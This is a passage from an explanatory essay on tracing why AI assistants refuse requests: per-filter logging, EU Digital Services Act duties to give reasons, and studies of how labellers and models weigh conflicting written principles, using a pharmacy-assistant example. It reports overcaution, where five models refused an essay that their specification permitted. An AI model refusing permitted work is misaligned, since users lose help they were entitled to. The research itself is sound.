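Full logging adds little computation when few requests are blocked, because a request that gets through has already passed every check. If five filters handle 1,000 requests, and the first blocks 20 while the others block none, a system that stops at the first block runs 4,920 checks. One that always continues runs 5,000, an increase of 1.6%. The assistant can refuse at once and run the extra checks afterwards, so the caller doesn't have to wait for them.

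Rules about replies are harder to check. To learn whether an output filter would have blocked request C, the chain has to let the model write the reply, including the dose that R1 bars it from telling strangers. The caller never sees this reply, but someone has to protect it. The fuller log also reveals more about callers' health. If a blocked action would change something, such as a patient's record, the later checks must run on a simulation.

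A rule in the prompt produces no separate verdict to log. To check whether that rule caused a refusal, the chain would have to run the request again with only that rule in the prompt, and the model might not respond the same way twice. It would be reasonable to rerun a sample of refusals and every request that led to a complaint, and to log the verdicts of ordinary filters every time.

### What EU law requires a company to explain

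The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already obliges some companies to give the reason for a restriction. Article 17 applies to *hosting services*, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. When such a service removes or demotes a user's content, stops payments for it, or suspends the service or the account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to give:

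- the type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers;
- the facts behind the decision, such as whether it followed a complaint;
- any relevant use of automated tools;
- the legal ground and why the content is illegal, or the contractual ground and why the content breaks the service's terms;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

A duty to state whether a restriction rests on a legal or a contractual ground comes close to identifying who imposed it. The pharmacy chain would have to cite a statute for R1 and its own terms for R3, so it could not present its stock policy as law.

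The distinction is coarse, though. A company may ban something in its terms under government pressure and then truthfully cite those terms. For a restriction like the one on request C, a service that stopped checking after the first block would identify only one of the two grounds, and the user might spend months contesting it before discovering the other.

Article 17 also has exceptions, including one for high-volume deceptive commercial content. Separate rules govern the explanation when an authority orders a removal under the DSA's own procedure.

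Probably none of this applies to a chatbot's refusal. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints the wording, which says the restriction must be imposed because "the information provided by the recipient of the service" is illegal or breaks the terms. When a chatbot declines to answer, it withholds text that the model would have written and usually leaves the user's own text in place.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web in response to prompts. ChatGPT was already subject to the Act's general rules. The additional duties that come with the designation, such as assessing risks to elections and minors, apply from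 January 2027.

The designation does not settle the question about refusals. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) reads it as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not "the part that talks". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) find that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions, and they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function on its own.

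It is also unclear whether a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is. They also argue that ChatGPT hosts its users' stored prompts and their *custom GPTs*, versions of the chatbot that paying users set up and can share, but they accept that the model's replies do not meet the definition. They are responding to Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that such models fall outside the definition altogether because the model, not the user, produces the text.

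On these readings, the position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Restriction | Does Article 17 require reasons? |
|---|---|
| Reddit removes a user's post | yes |
| OpenAI removes a user's public custom GPT | yes, on Lorente and Gardhouse's reading |
| OpenAI suspends an account over stored prompts | arguably, if storing prompts counts as hosting |
| ChatGPT's search drops a website | only if search engines are hosting services, and then the reasons go to the website |
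| ChatGPT declines to answer | probably not |
| The pharmacy assistant refuses request C | probably not |

The right to complain is narrower still. The lawyer Michael Terhaag says in Tebbe (2026), *ChatGPT, Reddit und Roblox*, that of the three services designated that day, only Reddit and Roblox are online platforms, which must give users a way to complain about deletions and blocks.

Article 40 of the DSA may do more for attribution. It lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation brings OpenAI under it. If OpenAI keeps each layer's verdict and has to share it, researchers could examine a closed service in some of the detail that published weights allow for DeepSeek. They would have to show that the refusals bear on a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or public health, which would be easier to show for political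 censorship than for a pharmacy's stock list.

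## How much judgement written principles leave open

A log of every layer's verdict would show that R1's filter blocked a reply, but not how much of that decision came from R1's wording and how much from the person or model that applied it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure this. They study the labels that companies use to train language models. A labeller, either a person or another model, sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Training then pushes the model towards the kind of reply labellers chose.

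Buyl and colleagues compare the labeller's freedom to a judge's. They borrow a distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that rules either apply or do not, while principles must be weighed against each other.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Take one request with two possible replies, reply 0 and reply 1. For each principle c, let v(c) be 1 if reply 1 follows the principle better, −1 if reply 0 does, and 0 if the principle favours neither. Every pair of replies then falls into exactly one of three groups:

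- **consensus**: v(c) ≠ 0 for at least one principle, and no two principles disagree;
- **conflict**: v(c) × v(c′) = −1 for some two principles c and c′;
- **indifference**: v(c) = 0 for every principle.

Let a be the labeller's own choice, on the same scale. Buyl and colleagues define two measures, where Pr(X | Y) is the share of the Y cases in which X is true:

arbitrariness = Pr(a × v(c) = −1 for some c | consensus and a ≠ 0)

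supremacy of c over c′ = Pr(a × v(c) = 1 | v(c) × v(c′) = −1 and a ≠ 0)

Arbitrariness is how often the labeller goes against a consensus. Supremacy is how often the labeller sides with one principle when it conflicts with another.

Suppose a labeller judges 100 pairs of draft replies for the pharmacy, with R1 to R3 as the principles:

| Request | Reply 1 | Reply 0 | R1 | R2 | R3 | Group | Pairs | Labeller picks reply 1 |
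|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | maximum safe dose and poison line | poison line only | −1 | 1 | −1 | conflict | 10 | 7 |
| B | explains what the medicine is for | declines | 0 | 0 | −1 | consensus | 30 | 12 |
| C | states the usual dose | declines | −1 | 0 | −1 | consensus | 40 | 2 |
| Which of two stocked painkillers is better? | recommends one | suggests asking a pharmacist | 0 | 0 | 0 | indifference | 20 | 11 |

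The labeller goes against the consensus in 14 of 70 pairs, so arbitrariness is 20%. R2's supremacy over R1 is 7 out of 10, or 0.7, and R1's supremacy over R2 is 0.3.

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for what the first formula measures, because the labeller who preferred an explanation in twelve of the B pairs may have carefully considered R3 and decided it was a bad rule. The consensus in the B pairs also depends on R3 alone, since the definition requires only one principle to favour a response.

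### Twenty-one principles and two sets of labels

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public datasets labelled by people, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 test pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422). The 21 principles came from the starting list of an earlier project on writing AI principles with the public. Two of them are almost exact opposites, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. GPT-4o judged which reply, if either, followed each principle better.

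The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. The other 80–85% showed either consensus or indifference. Arbitrariness varied widely between labellers:

| Labeller | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

Tossing a coin would go against half of all consensus pairs, so 28.9% is closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The test compared GPT-4o's overall preferences with its own earlier answers about what each principle favoured, so its very low scores are not independent evidence of good judgement.

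The figures for people also depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. If that interpretation was wrong, a sensible human label could count as arbitrary. The labellers also did not work from these 21 principles, which Buyl and colleagues chose afterwards. Anthropic had largely let them follow their own intuitions about what was harmful. The 28.9% therefore shows how wrong an auditor could be to assume that a harmlessness dataset follows a reasonable-looking list of principles, not that the labellers disobeyed their instructions.

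When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and the lowest to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as expected in a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle won all its conflicts. Under a fixed priority rule, such as Cedar's rule that a prohibition overrides any permission, the higher-priority side would win every conflict and so have a supremacy of 1.

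### Stress-testing a company's specification

Buyl and colleagues took their pairs from existing data. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, instead generated requests designed to make values collide. (This is a different team from the one that tested many-tier instructions.) Their method had four steps:

1. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization".
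2. Three language models wrote a request for each pair that forced a trade-off, along with versions in which the user already leaned towards one value. In one, a user needs a paragraph for the board promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered.
4. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for a reply that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it. An automated step then placed every reply on the scale.

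Zhang and colleagues measure disagreement on a request by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and taking the larger. They treat 1.5 or above as high. If six models scored 1 and six scored 4, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5.

Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of the models. Every request was built to be difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Different companies also train their models on different documents, so disagreement between their models doesn't necessarily mean that any one document is at fault.

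For that reason, Zhang and colleagues looked separately at five OpenAI models and the company's Model Spec, in its April 2025 edition. Three models, one of which (o3) was also among the five being tested, judged whether each reply complied. A reply counted as flagged if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 requests, and the last column is calculated from the other two:

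| Requests | At least one model flagged | All five flagged | All five, as a share of requests with any flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Zhang and colleagues take the third column as a sign of problems in the document, because if five models try different approaches and none complies, perhaps no reply could comply. All five models were flagged on 9.7% of requests in the range with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% in the range with the least.

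The last column makes this evidence look weaker, because flags of every kind become more common as disagreement rises, while the share of flagged requests on which all five models fail barely changes. Much of the increase may come from harder requests. Still, if the text were sound, one would expect that share to fall, because more varied replies give more chances of an acceptable one.

The individual cases are more convincing than the totals. Some requests had both a legitimate research use and a possible harmful one, so answering broke the Model Spec's safety restrictions and refusing broke its principle of assuming the best intentions. Another request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model's answer emphasized social equity and another's emphasized the market. The judges found that both answers broke the objectivity rules, but it is hard to say what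 a neutral answer would have been.

This method finds conflicts in ordinary prose, without translating it into Cedar or marking its scope by hand, and produces a concrete request for each one. It cannot prove that no conflicts remain. It also misses some conflicts, because a contradiction in the text can stay hidden if every model has learned the same habit. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so they did not disagree. Yet Zhang and colleagues point out that the refusals went against the Model Spec's principle of presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and against its example of a model writing a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising.

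The judges had trouble interpreting the text too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 replies, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 found nothing false in it, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that omitting two well-established theories violated the factual accuracy requirement. They disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate, which the document does not specify.

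### One detailed constitution for several models

One response to such disagreements is to write the missing answer into the text. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tried this at the technology company Cisco. They replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long "constitutions", each containing decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. When two models disagreed about a conversation, an AI system traced the disagreement to a section of the text and drafted a correction, which a person accepted, changed or rejected.

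Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then labelled real ChatGPT conversations under both kinds of definition. They gave separate labels for harmful intent and harmful content. The table shows how often five of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, per 1,000 conversations:

| Model | Label | Paragraph | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
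| GPT-5.4 | harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | harassment, content | 66.2 | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | non-violent crime, intent | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The first row shows a 57-fold reduction, the largest in the study. The difference in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance. A paragraph already defines hate speech fairly well, so the longer text added less.

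Part of the improvement may come from narrower definitions. The constitution for harassment excludes fiction with no real target and hostility towards the AI itself, so it leaves fewer conversations to flag. Two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two of them, even if they interpret the text very differently. On HarmBench, a set of test prompts in which harmful requests are common, three leading models using the same constitution for non-violent crime still disagreed on intent in 84 cases per 1,000, while three people using the same document disagreed in 301.

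People did worse partly because they stopped following the document. Some reacted to a death threat that had no identifiable target. Others filed a case under a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition. Berlin and Swanda suggest that text this detailed is more than a person can keep in mind. If so, greater precision may also make the rules harder for the people they affect to read and contest. Cisco has not published the constitutions because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour, so outsiders cannot check the result with the same texts.

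On the ChatGPT conversations, the three leading models still disagreed 191 times under the constitutions. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample by hand and found that most of the cases were genuinely ambiguous. The models cited real but different provisions. For example, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exception for education. A person could decide only by using their own view of how suspicious to be of the user. The constitutions include a setting for this, with values such as "HIGH" and "MODERATE", but the models interpreted those words differently as well.

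Berlin and Swanda report that the new answers came from resolving contradictions between three existing Cisco texts for each category: a public description, a workbook for human labellers and a prompt in its software. When the texts disagreed, for instance on whether criticism of a public figure's work can be harassment, the team debated the point and wrote down a ruling. The team could do this because Cisco controlled all three texts. R1 and R2 come from a national parliament and a regional authority, and no single team has the power to merge them.

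### The relocation argument

Two recent papers give philosophical support to the sceptic's view that explicit rules only move the value choices elsewhere. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, relies partly on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Their shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

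1. In some cases, the written principles conflict or are silent.
2. The system has to do something in those cases.
3. What it does depends on a judgement that is not in the text.
4. So some of the values that govern the system lie outside the text.

Razeghi lists places where the missing judgement can enter, including the instructions to labellers, the rule for breaking ties and the method of combining several people's labels. Spizzirri argues that a model trained on written principles develops a weighting of them in its parameters that even its designers cannot read.

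Written principles clearly conflict or fail to address a case in some instances, and the studies by Buyl and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both give examples, but how often this happens is less certain. The finding that 15–20% of pairs conflict applies to broad principles such as "be helpful", two of which are near opposites. R1 is much more specific, and narrower rules should conflict less often within one party's document, though rules from rival parties might conflict more.

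Buyl and colleagues found that 80–85% of pairs show consensus or indifference, which only partly answers the sceptic. The labeller has nothing to decide when there is consensus, but has a completely open choice when the principles are indifferent, so the figure combines the cases where written principles work best and worst. Indifference does not always leave a value choice to the labeller, however. If two replies give the same opening hours in different words, no principle separates them and nothing important depends on the choice.

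Spizzirri adds that a text can stop giving a clear answer as the world changes. For example, a rule might require "transparency", which once meant giving a clear explanation. When a model can write clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, "transparency" could mean either a clear explanation or a faithful one, and the rule does not specify which.

The system has to act, since declining to answer is also an act. The assistant could pass the call to a pharmacist, who would then have to make the same judgement. Spizzirri objects that asking a person every time does not scale. This is a serious problem for a chatbot with millions of users, but much less of one for a pharmacy that refers only its overdose calls. Referral also leaves the judgement to someone who can be asked to explain it.

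The weakest premise is that the deciding judgement is missing from the text. Spizzirri gives the example of a constitution that tells a model to be helpful and harmless, and rightly says that this states a conflict without resolving it. But a text can also include a priority rule, such as "R2 overrides R1 when someone reports an overdose". Spizzirri replies that a rule for ranking values is itself a value that someone has to choose. He argues that any reason for the choice rests on a further value, so the chain of reasons either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends.

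That reply concerns how people justify a ranking, not where they record it. The pharmacy's medical director may have no final proof that R2 should come first, but once she writes the ranking into the text, a program can apply it and a critic can object to it. If Isaiah Berlin was right, no ranking of the two values is uniquely correct, but people can still adopt one openly.

The premise still holds in a weaker form, because someone has to apply the new rule too. The translation into formal rules showed that "overdose" has at least two defensible readings, and a definition would contain more words that need interpreting. But each step can leave less to interpret. In Berlin and Swanda's study, longer definitions removed most, but not all, of the disagreement between models.

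The conclusion therefore holds for some cases, but a sceptic would need it to hold for nearly all of them to show that written rules merely relocate values. Spizzirri claims less than that. He argues against specifications that people have stopped revising, especially in powerful systems that act on their own. He accepts that fixed rules are often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside, which is a fair description of the pharmacy assistant.

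### Narrowing the gap, and what it costs

Razeghi wants companies to record why one principle prevailed over another, as a judge gives reasons, so that others can review the choice. He also values Buyl and colleagues' measures because they make such choices visible. The pharmacy chain could use them before launch by having its model judge pairs of replies to many different overdose calls. If the supremacy of R2 over R1 were 0.7, the chain would know that neither rule always won. It would then have to read the calls to learn whether the other 30% differed in some important way or the model was inconsistent.

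Such a test covers only the replies in the pairs. In a real call, the assistant might do something that neither reply includes, such as asking how long ago the father took the tablets. Razeghi expresses this limit as an inequality. Let L be the highest possible harm score for a reply, and let TV be the distance between the model's own replies and those in the test, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap:

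|average harm in use − average harm in the test| ≤ 2 × L × TV

The factor of 2 is unnecessary for harm scores that run from 0 to L. If L is 1, TV is 0.3 and the average harm in testing is 0.05, the average harm in use could still be as high as 0.35.

A ranking that a company finds in its labels may also fail to reach the finished model. Buyl and colleagues compared how different labellers rank the principles, using a *discrepancy* that is 0% for the same order, 100% for the reverse and about 50% on average for unrelated rankings. They trained two reward models, which learn to score replies as the human labellers would, and these stayed fairly close to people's ranking, with a discrepancy of 14–21%. They then used those scores to train two small language models, whose discrepancy was 44–71%, slightly higher than before the training. Larger models with better training might do better.

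Rewriting the principles is a more direct way to reduce discretion, but Buyl and colleagues warn that while more specific principles conflict less often, they also leave more cases without guidance. Adding principles covers those cases but probably creates new conflicts.

Both effects of a more specific rule appear if the pharmacy chain limits R2 to callers who report more than the official daily maximum. Suppose the father took twelve tablets, the maximum is sixteen and his doctor prescribed four:

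| Choice between replies | With the original R2, read to cover this call | With the narrower R2 |
|---|---|---|
| dose and poison line, or poison line only | conflict: R2 against R1 and R3 | consensus: R1 and R3 favour leaving out the dose |
| poison line only, or a refusal | consensus: R2 favours the poison line | indifference: no rule favours either |

The narrower wording removes the conflict over the dose, but it also removes the only rule that required the assistant to give the caller the poison line's number. A chain that counted only conflicts would record the new wording as an improvement.

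Cisco's constitutions show the opposite effect. Cisco kept adding rulings to cover cases the text didn't address, and most of the remaining disagreements came from cases to which more than one provision applied. The additions were still worthwhile because far fewer cases remained in dispute. But Cisco was ruling on its own categories, so it was free to decide what they meant. The pharmacy chain has that freedom only with R3. If it adds a ruling to R2, it is deciding on the regional authority's behalf which callers the authority meant to protect.
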